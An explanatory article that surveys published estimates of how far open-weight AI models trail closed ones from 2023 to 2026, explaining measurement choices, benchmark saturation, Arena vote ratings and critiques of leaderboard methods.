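# Published estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed AI models, 2023 to 2026

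## What the gap is and how it is expressed

Some companies publish their large AI models as files that anyone can download and run (open-weight models), while others keep theirs on their own computers and sell access (closed models). Since 2023, research institutes, government evaluators, benchmarking firms and independent researchers have tried to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, mostly by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

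Published estimates of the gap in spring 2026 range from about two months to about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a downloadable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. The independent researcher yaroslavvb (2026) estimated its lag at 2.2 months in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated it at about eight. The research institute Epoch AI put the average gap for January to May at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at eight to ten months on tests with non-public questions.

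Disagreement between research groups explains only part of the spread in estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's own work, includes estimates ranging from three months (October 2025) to six or seven months (October 2026, for hacking skills alone). Comparing these numbers requires knowing what each one measures.

### Open-weight, closed and open source

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It defines a closed model as one whose parameters are private and which users can reach only through interfaces its developer controls. The interface is usually an API,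 which lets a customer's program send requests to the developer's servers.

A model becomes open-weight on the day its developer releases the weights, which can be later than the day the developer announces the model. When AISI published its results in summer 2026, it was still waiting for the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had scheduled for release at the end of July.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open source AI by four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. The Initiative holds that weights alone do not secure these freedoms. A developer who publishes only the weights withholds the training code and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training or trace the source of a bias.

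Hardly any prominent model meets that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the training data that the Initiative asks for. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) reports that the Initiative also objected to the licence of LLaMa, which Meta released in February 2023, because it ruled out commercial reuse. Because licences can restrict use, Epoch AI's table of models sorts downloadable ones into "unrestricted", "restricted use" and "non-commercial".

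The licence and the missing data make little difference to the measurements. In these estimates, a model generally counts as open if its weights can be downloaded, even when "open source" appears in the title, as it does in yaroslavvb's.

The other side of the comparison is the closed frontier, the best score that any publicly released closed model has reached up to a given date. The estimates therefore leave out models that laboratories keep in-house. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI says that its own figure may be too low for a similar reason, because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

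### Points and months

Suppose that five models, all invented, take the same test in the course of one year.

| Release date | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A | closed | 50 |
| 1 May | B | closed | 60 |
| 1 June | X | open | 55 |
| 1 September | C | closed | 72 |
| 1 November | Y | open | 60 |

The score gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on the same date. In the example, it is 60 − 55 = 5 points on 1 June. The release of closed model C on 1 September raises it to 72 − 55 = 17, and open-weight model Y lowers it to 12 in November. A single day's reading therefore depends a good deal on who released a model last. On Epoch AI's index, the gap averaged 8 points from January to May 2026; on 1 September, by Mozilla's count, it was 5. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle".

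The time lag is how much earlier a closed model had reached the level that an open-weight model reaches now. Y scores 60, and B had scored 60 on 1 May, so Y is six months behind. No closed model scored exactly 55, but B went past that level on 1 May, so X is one month behind. yaroslavvb writes the rule as a formula. For an open-weight model with score *S* and release date *D*,

gap = *D* − *T*,

where *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored *S* or more.

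Most of the estimates are in months because points on one scale cannot be compared with points on another. Epoch AI's gap is 8 points. The gap is 9 points in yaroslavvb's data for June 2026, where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 60. It is 31 points in Raschka's data for 3 December 2026, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. These are three different scales, so the larger number in Raschka's data does not mean that open-weight models fell further behind during the year.

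Expressing the gap in months has its own drawback, because the result depends on how quickly closed models improve. A three-month lag can mean a large difference in ability when they improve quickly, while a small difference can take a year to build up if they stall. GLM-5.2 had a lag of 3.4 months, measured from when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the same level, but it was still 9 points below the best closed model at the time. yaroslavvb warns that the lag applies to a given level of capability and does not measure the distance to the closed frontier.

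The gap in scores is more useful to someone choosing a model today, while the gap in time is more useful to someone preparing for what open-weight models will make possible, as AISI is. A developer can monitor a closed model, block abusive users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses those options once the weights are public. The lag gives cyber defenders with access to the best closed systems time to prepare before similar abilities might become available without the same safeguards.

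### The closed frontier is a staircase

The closed frontier does not rise smoothly. In the invented table it stands at 50 until the end of April, at 60 until the end of August, and at 72 from then on. Y's score of 60 sits on a step that is four months long, so the question of how old that level is has two correct answers:

- A closed model *first reached* 60 on 1 May, six months before Y came out.
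- A score of 60 was *last the best* on 31 August, the day before C came out, which is two months before Y.

The two answers differ by four months, which is how long B led. For X, the answer to both questions is one month, because its score of 55 falls between two steps of the frontier. The frontier passed that level on 1 May, so 30 April was the last day on which no closed model was better.

So the choice matters only when an open-weight model ties with an earlier closed one. Exact ties are rare, but benchmark scores have margins of error, and an analyst who counts differences within those margins as ties will find many.

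Raschka and yaroslavvb measure the lag from the date a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level. Epoch AI measures it from the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. On the same scores, Epoch AI's lag can only be equal or shorter.

A looser method is to pick the closed model that an open-weight model most resembles and count from its release, as CAISI does when it likens DeepSeek V4 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5. This works well when there is a close match. If an open-weight model falls halfway between two closed models, the gap could be, for example, five months or one month, depending on which closed model is chosen.

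### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far measure how old the closed model is that today's best open-weight model matches. Many readers probably care more about when open-weight models will match today's best closed model.

The same interval answers both questions, but for different dates. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024 and was the first closed model to cross several score thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. That interval is the gap in September 2024 if the gap is measured forward, as the time the lead lasted, and the gap in January 2025 if it is measured backward.

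Only the backward-looking question can be answered now, because the other depends on intervals that have not ended. In the invented table, C reached 72 on 1 September. No open-weight model had matched it by 1 November, so we know only that this lead will last more than two months.

Dropping the unfinished intervals, those where open-weight models have not yet matched the closed models' level, would make the estimate worse. Open-weight models can have matched a recent level only if they did so quickly, so an average over the matched levels alone is too short. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this by dating each interval to the open-weight model's release, which also makes the latest figure comparable with earlier ones.

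Answering the forward-looking question requires a forecast, and such forecasts are fragile. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The line reached zero around 3 December. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the same exercise on 18 of the firm's measures showed an average lag that stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a different index from the same firm.

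That 93 days is the lag *today*. Raschka also gives the lag *at release* for the same model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Over the next 29 days the lag grew to 93 days, although neither model changed. Likewise, in the invented table, Y is six months behind on the day it comes out and seven months behind on 1 December, while the score gap stays at 12 points.

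The lag at release describes one model, while the lag today describes the whole field and grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. An analyst who measures the lag today just after a strong open-weight release will get a lower figure than one who measures it six weeks later, even if developers are progressing at the same pace as before.

### Open against closed is not China against the United States

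Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are mostly American, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is easily confused with the gap between Chinese and American ones. According to Mozilla's figures for August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. CAISI's eight-month figure compares the most capable publicly released American models with the most capable Chinese ones. It can also stand in for the open-closed lag because DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, was open-weight. That would no longer be true if the best Chinese model were closed.

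Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), and Epoch AI's table lists the earlier Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Such models count toward China in comparisons by country and toward the closed side in comparisons of open and closed models. Whether Qwen4-Max is now the best Chinese model depends on the test. Alibaba said that it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Stan reports scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

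Some American models are also open-weight. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon also included Mistral Large 4, from a French company, which counts as open in a comparison of open and closed models but falls outside a comparison of American and Chinese models.

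The gap for Chinese open-weight models has not always matched the gap for open-weight models overall. When *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were nearly the same for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese-only gap was clearly larger, so an open-closed figure from 2023 is a poor guide to where China stood. By the end of 2026, American open-weight models trailed Chinese ones. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

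## Early comparisons on separate benchmarks, 2023 to early 2025

The first attempts to measure the gap compared scores on one benchmark at a time. Comparisons in 2023 usually measured open-weight models against ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, even though OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 had been available since March 2023. In November 2024, Epoch AI published an estimate of the gap in months.

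### Catching up with ChatGPT

After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, many developers tried to improve it cheaply by training it further (fine-tuning) on answers collected from ChatGPT, hoping to pass ChatGPT's abilities on to a model that anyone could run. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A Google memo leaked in May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", became the best-known statement of the view that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage.

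That same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this optimism was justified in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of imitation data, much of it ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

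On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, however, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. When Gudibande and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling the test, it scored 27. A developer can therefore close most of the gap on one benchmark by training for it, without narrowing the general gap.

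The raters missed this because the imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning, and the most heavily fine-tuned model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The imitation models often got facts wrong, but raters without expert knowledge could easily overlook the errors. The evaluation also excluded coding prompts, one of the areas where imitation had not helped, because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

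The study covered only small models and fairly simple fine-tuning. The measured benchmark gap may also be somewhat too large, because ChatGPT could have seen some of the test questions in training. Still, scores improved steadily with larger base models but not with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers needed better base models.

Six months later, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the many tasks on which an open-weight model had reportedly matched or beaten ChatGPT, which the survey represented with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenChat-3.5, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 71.3 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 57.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. On the programming test HumanEval, OpenChat-3.5 scored 77.4 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 48.1. GPT-3.5-turbo stayed ahead on most tests with long documents,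 and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had the best results on safety.

A survey of open-weight models' successes cannot measure how far they trailed overall. Using ChatGPT as the target also makes the gap look smaller than it would against GPT-4. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged seven benchmarks, the open-weight Yi-34B scored 69.4, compared with 70.2 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 85.4 for GPT-4.

### Percentages and points

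Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, an annual survey of the field, compared open-weight and closed models on ten benchmarks and reported a median advantage of 24.2% for closed models. The percentage is the gap in points divided by the open-weight model's score.

Such a median can hide variation, as the scores below show. Chen and colleagues collected them in a later revision of their paper, which also covers models from December 2023. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

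| Benchmark | Best open-weight | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead in points | GPT-4's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 29.7 | 23.6 | −6.1 | −20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 77.4 | 67.0 | −10.4 | −13% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.30 | 8.99 | 0.69 | 8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.6 | 92.0 | 10.4 | 13% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (average of seven) | 69.4 | 85.4 | 15.9 | 23% |
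| ALFWorld (tasks in a simulated home) | 59.7 | 84.3 | 24.6 | 41% |
| InterCode-CTF (hacking puzzles) | 22.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 68% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 5.3 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 100% |

The median relative lead is about 18%, but that figure describes none of the eight benchmarks well. GPT-4 was behind on two of them and scored twice as high on another. Its large relative leads are all on tests where a model has to act over several steps. The median does not reflect this pattern, and it would be the same if GPT-4 had scored 50 on WebArena.

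Relative differences also exaggerate gaps between low scores. WebArena has the largest relative lead in the table, but GPT-4 led by twice as many points on GSM8K. Relative and absolute differences are easy to mix up. Chen and colleagues describe the coding model WizardCoder as 19.1% better than GPT-3.5-turbo on HumanEval in absolute terms, but the scores in their table, 57.3 and 48.1, differ by 9.2 points, or 19.1% in relative terms.

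### Epoch AI's "about one year"

Epoch AI's November 2024 report estimated that the best open model trailed the best closed ones by about one year. According to Time magazine, the institute analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the best open and closed ones on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, as well as by the computing power used to train them.

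The report's single figure covered lags that differed by more than a year depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI later gave these lags as 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 20 months on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. In August 2025, Epoch AI put its earlier range at 5 to 22 months.

The best-known example of an open model catching up with a closed one was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Time reported that open models took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Llama's. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also gives a lag of more than a year, using a separate coding benchmark called WeirdML.

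GPT-4 is an unusual starting point for measuring the gap because it led for so long. On the composite index that Epoch AI later built, it held the top position for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If Llama 3.1 405B had only matched GPT-4, it would have been 16 months behind counting from GPT-4's release, but about four months behind counting from the day GPT-4 lost the lead.

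Matching one model to another is also less clear-cut than a figure like 16 months suggests. These are some of the GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI had published by February 2025:

| Release date | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | GPT-4 (June version) | closed | 33% |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 43% |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | closed | 48% |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3-70B | open | 38% |
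| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | closed | 49% |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 56% |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | open | 51% |

The first closed model to score at least 51% was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama score has a standard deviation of about three points, and if any closed model within three points counts as a match, the earliest is Claude 3 Opus and the lag is 4.6 months. Both figures may differ from the six months in Epoch AI's report, which may have used different scores or a different rule. GPT-4 is not a close match on this benchmark, since the smaller Llama 3-70B had already passed it in April.

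Time added that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next generation, Llama 4, as an open model. Meta published the weights of the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but by then a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, had already narrowed the gap.

### The February 2025 update

The gap still looked wide in December 2024. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition math problems.

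DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. In its 7 February update, Epoch AI put it 2 points behind OpenAI's o3-mini, the new leader on MATH Level 5, and wrote that the gap had shrunk significantly.

The fall from 29 points to 2 in about two months overstates how much changed. The earlier figure compared one of OpenAI's strongest models with a very small one, Phi-4, which has only about 15 billion parameters and can run on a home computer. Closed models also had little room to improve on MATH Level 5, since OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 81% in September 2024, leaving at most 19 points to gain.

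### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model a person could run at home on a single top-end gaming graphics card was 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

The first step was to work out how large such a model can be. The card's memory has to hold the model's weights, some working memory for the text in progress and some overhead. Epoch AI assumed compressed weights that take up 0.54 bytes per parameter. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that gives

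13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (working memory) + 2.0 (overhead) = 22.2 GiB,

which just fits into the 22.4 GiB of Nvidia's RTX 4090. (A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.) The newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has room for about 40 billion parameters.

The institute then picked out the best open-weight models below the size limit at each point in time, and collected their scores and those of the best models of any size. It fitted a straight line through each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag:

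| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of many benchmarks) | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (ratings from users' votes) | 12.4 |

Individual models in the data follow this pattern. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released on 15 July 2025, scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, 82 on MMLU-Pro and 51 on the composite index. OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, was the first closed model in the data to reach each of those scores, with 75, 84 and 52. The LG model was therefore 7.3 months behind on all three measures, but the measures are not independent because the composite index includes the other two tests.

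The vote-based lag is the outlier, and it was shrinking because the small models' ratings were rising by 125 points a year and the frontier's by 80. An average over the whole period therefore overstates the lag at the end. Alibaba's small Qwen3 model of 29 July 2025 had a rating of 1,382. The first closed model to pass that level was o1, less than eight months earlier.

Epoch AI warned that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Its size limit is also generous for models that reason at length before answering. These can write 20,000 tokens, which takes about 15 GiB of working memory instead of 6.6 GiB and leaves room only for a smaller model.

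The result is surprisingly close to the 2024 estimate that open models of any size were about a year behind. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but the consumer estimate suggests that the 2024 figure was out of date by mid-2025, because the best open model of any size can hardly have been further behind than the best one that fits on a gaming graphics card.

### Saturation, borrowed scores and missing models

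A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, which both open and closed models have effectively solved. The score gap on such a test shrinks towards zero whether or not open-weight models are catching up, because closed models can barely raise their scores any further.

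By August 2025 this was beginning to happen on MMLU-Pro. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the best closed model's score rose from 84 to 87 on that test and from 52 to 69 on the composite index. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0 32B was 17 points behind the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4, on the index but only 5 points behind on MMLU-Pro, where the two looked nearly equal.

Hard tests have the opposite problem when they are new. In Epoch AI's results, Llama 2-70B, one of the leading open-weight models of 2023, scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, the score expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4 scored 33%, but the 8-point difference is a poor measure of the gap between the two models. A benchmark is informative only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the models being compared, so a comparison over several years has to switch tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, later did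 this by dividing the years since 2022 into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each.

A second weakness is that no one had tested every model on every benchmark under the same conditions, so analysts filled gaps with the developers' own figures. Epoch AI used these only as a last resort, because they tend to be slightly higher than independent results. It read one score, for Mistral Small 3 on MMLU-Pro, from the charts in Mistral's announcement. Independent results also vary. Claude 2.1 has 36% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's February data and 32% in its August data.

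A difference of a few percentage points in a benchmark score can change the estimated lag considerably. If Llama 3.1 405B had scored 49% on GPQA Diamond instead of 51%, the first closed model to match it would have been GPT-4o, and its lag would have been more than two months instead of about one.

Each lag estimate depends on very few models. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the data, Llama 3.1 405B would have been ahead of every closed model in July 2024, and its lag would have been zero. If Meta had released the same model three months later, its lag would have been three months longer. Fitting trend lines, as in the consumer-card estimate, makes the result less dependent on any one release but can hide a sudden change such as the arrival of DeepSeek-R1.

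Epoch AI moved away from separate benchmarks in October 2025, when it estimated a three-month lag using its own composite index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. *How far behind are open models?* uses the older approach of measuring the lag one benchmark at a time.

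## People's votes: the Stanford AI Index and the Arena leaderboard

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs the best-known ranking of AI models based on people's votes. Users keep supplying new prompts and only judge which of two answers is better, so the ranking does not saturate as a benchmark with fixed questions does. Stanford's AI Index compared open-weight and closed models on ten benchmarks in 2024, but took its headline figures for 2025 and 2026 from Arena.

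### From votes to ratings

The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how Arena collects votes. A user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The user learns the models' names only after voting.

The research group LMSYS launched the leaderboard in May 2023, using the Elo system from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports the first ratings. Arena now fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, to all the votes at once. Each AI model gets one number for its strength, and the fitted numbers are those that make the recorded votes most probable.

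On the chess scale that Arena uses, the ratings *R* of models A and B give

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)).

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model with an equal rating, and a 64% chance if it leads by 100 points. The lead can also be calculated from the votes. If users prefer model A in 57 of 100 votes, the odds are 57/43, or about 1.33. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.122, and multiplying by 400 gives a lead of 49 points.

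Ratings can be used to compare two models even if no user has compared them directly. If A leads B by 49 points and B leads C by 49, then A leads C by 98 and should win 64% of its contests with C. This assumes that people's preferences between A and C are consistent with their preferences between each model and B.

### One series, two headlines

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), listed "Open-weight models catch up" among its highlights. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model on Arena had fallen from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* described the gap as having reopened, from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

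Arena's own leaderboard gives a more recent figure. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1,527 (Arena, 2026). Closed models held the top 15 places, and the 15th scored 1,493. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1,481. The best open-weight model was therefore between 34 and 46 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

The table puts these figures in date order. The win rates come from the formula above.

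| Date | Source | Closed lead in points | Closed lead in % | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2026 edition | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| January 2024 | 2025 edition | about 90 | 8.0% | 63% |
| August 2024 | 2026 edition | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | 2025 edition | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 edition | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 edition | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
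| November 2026 | Arena | 34 to 46 | 2.3% to 3.1% | 55% to 57% |

(The 2025 edition gives no ratings for January 2024. The 90 points assume that the best open-weight model was rated between 1,100 and 1,200.)

The two headlines mostly reflect the dates each edition compared. The 2025 edition started when the gap was still wide, and the 2026 edition started when it had almost closed. From January 2024 to March 2026, the gap more than halved. From May 2023 to March 2026, it shrank by more than two-thirds, with nearly all of the narrowing before August 2024.

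The gap was slightly smaller in February 2025 than in August 2024. In the 2026 edition, DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1 that month. Stanford HAI presents this as the gap between China and the United States, but R1 was open-weight and o1 was closed, so it is also a gap between open and closed models.

### Arena's changes to old ratings

The table has two rows for February 2025 because the two editions give different ratings for that month. In the 2025 edition, Google has the best model with 1,385, and DeepSeek's best has 1,362. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o1 leads with 1,405, and DeepSeek-R1 has 1,400, which is 38 points above DeepSeek's rating in the 2025 edition.

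The most likely reason is style control, an adjustment for the way answers look. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists to the calculation, so that it could attribute part of a win to style instead of to the model. Length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini dropped below most frontier models, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the leading open-weight model, rose substantially.

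The 2026 edition uses ratings with style control, while the 2025 edition does not mention style control. LMSYS (2024) introduced the adjustment in late August 2024, so Arena must have calculated any style-controlled ratings for May 2023 afterwards. The 2026 series is therefore at least partly a later reconstruction, and its figures should not be combined with those of the 2025 edition. Combining them produces the apparent rise from 0.5% in August 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Within the 2026 edition, the gap was slightly smaller in February than in August.

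Style control is probably an improvement for this purpose, because ChatGPT's style easily misled the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study. But it may also remove some real differences, because longer answers can be better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Arena has changed its method in other ways since. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and revised how it gives extra weight to contests between models that appear less often. In May 2026 it started counting votes from a new kind of contest, including past votes, and warned that scores might shift slightly. Arena has also published the full history of its leaderboards with and without style control, so anyone can now compare different dates on the same basis.

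### What 3.3% means

Claude Opus 4.6, the best closed model in March 2026, had a rating of 1,503. A lead of 3.3% at that level is about 50 points. The exact figure is 49, since the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, had 1,454. Arena users comparing the two would be expected to prefer Claude's answer 57 times in 100 and GLM-5's 43 times. (The 2026 edition gives the same lead as 3.4% elsewhere, which is 49 points divided by the lower rating instead of the higher one.)

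Unlike the win rate, the percentage lead isn't meaningful, because it depends on the number Arena adds to its scores. Arena multiplies its raw strength estimates by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, and calls this "purely cosmetic". Without the added 1,000, the two models would score 503 and 454, and Claude's lead would be 10.8%. If Arena added 2,000 instead, the lead would be 2.0%. The expected win rate would be 57% in all three cases.

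For the same reason, a given lead shrinks in percentage terms as ratings rise. A 49-point lead is 3.4% of GLM-5's rating but would have been 4.3% of the rating of Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model in May 2023.

The 1.7% corresponded to an expected win rate of 53%, but press accounts rarely explain this. Scientific American reported the 8% and 1.7% as a "performance gap", which suggests that open-weight models performed 1.7% worse. Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report* turned the 8% into percentage points, as if the ratings were test scores out of 100.

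### The 3.3% and the 2.7%

The 2026 edition also reports that the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 2.7%. Dola-Seed was rated 1,464 and must count as closed, because it would otherwise have been the best open-weight model too. That was GLM-5, which is also Chinese. Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 by 49 points and Dola-Seed by 39. Stanford HAI calculated the two percentages differently, dividing by the higher rating for the 3.3% gap between closed and open-weight models and by the lower one for the 2.7%.

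The gap between closed and open-weight models is easy to confuse with the gap between the United States and China because the two used to be the same. In February 2025, DeepSeek's model was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one, so the 2025 edition gives 1,385 against 1,362, or 1.7%, for both gaps. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* presented those two ratings as the gap between the United States and China, while Scientific American gave the same 1.7% as the gap between closed and open-weight models. Both were right at the time, but by March 2026 the two gaps were different.

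### Private testing and unequal data

The main objection to these figures is that Arena gave large closed developers an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own open-weight models compete on Arena.

One part of the objection concerns private testing, in which Arena let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one that did best. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, although the paper elsewhere gives a gain of about 100 points for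 only 10 versions.

Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of ratings the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades to zero as new users vote. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

Arena is right that luck fades with more votes, but a developer also gains by learning which version voters like. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097 although the company considered them about equally good. Some of that difference may be luck, but any real part of it will remain as votes accumulate. Arena regards this kind of testing as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But it is a problem for measuring the gap, since the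 version that Arena's voters prefer may be no better at anything else.

The other part of the objection concerns data. Developers receive prompts from the contests their models take part in, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues' estimate for both kinds of open model together is 38.6%, which is closer to Arena's figure.

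Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different data mixtures to measure how much Arena data helps. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result does not show how many points a developer would gain from real voters.

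Closed developers had more of the data, which probably made the gap look larger than it was. It is less clear which side private testing favored. Meta used it most, testing 27 versions before releasing its open-weight Llama 4, compared with 10 for Google in the first three months of 2025. Arena said the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then separately added the downloadable version, which ranked 260th in November 2026, below the older Llama 3.1 405B.

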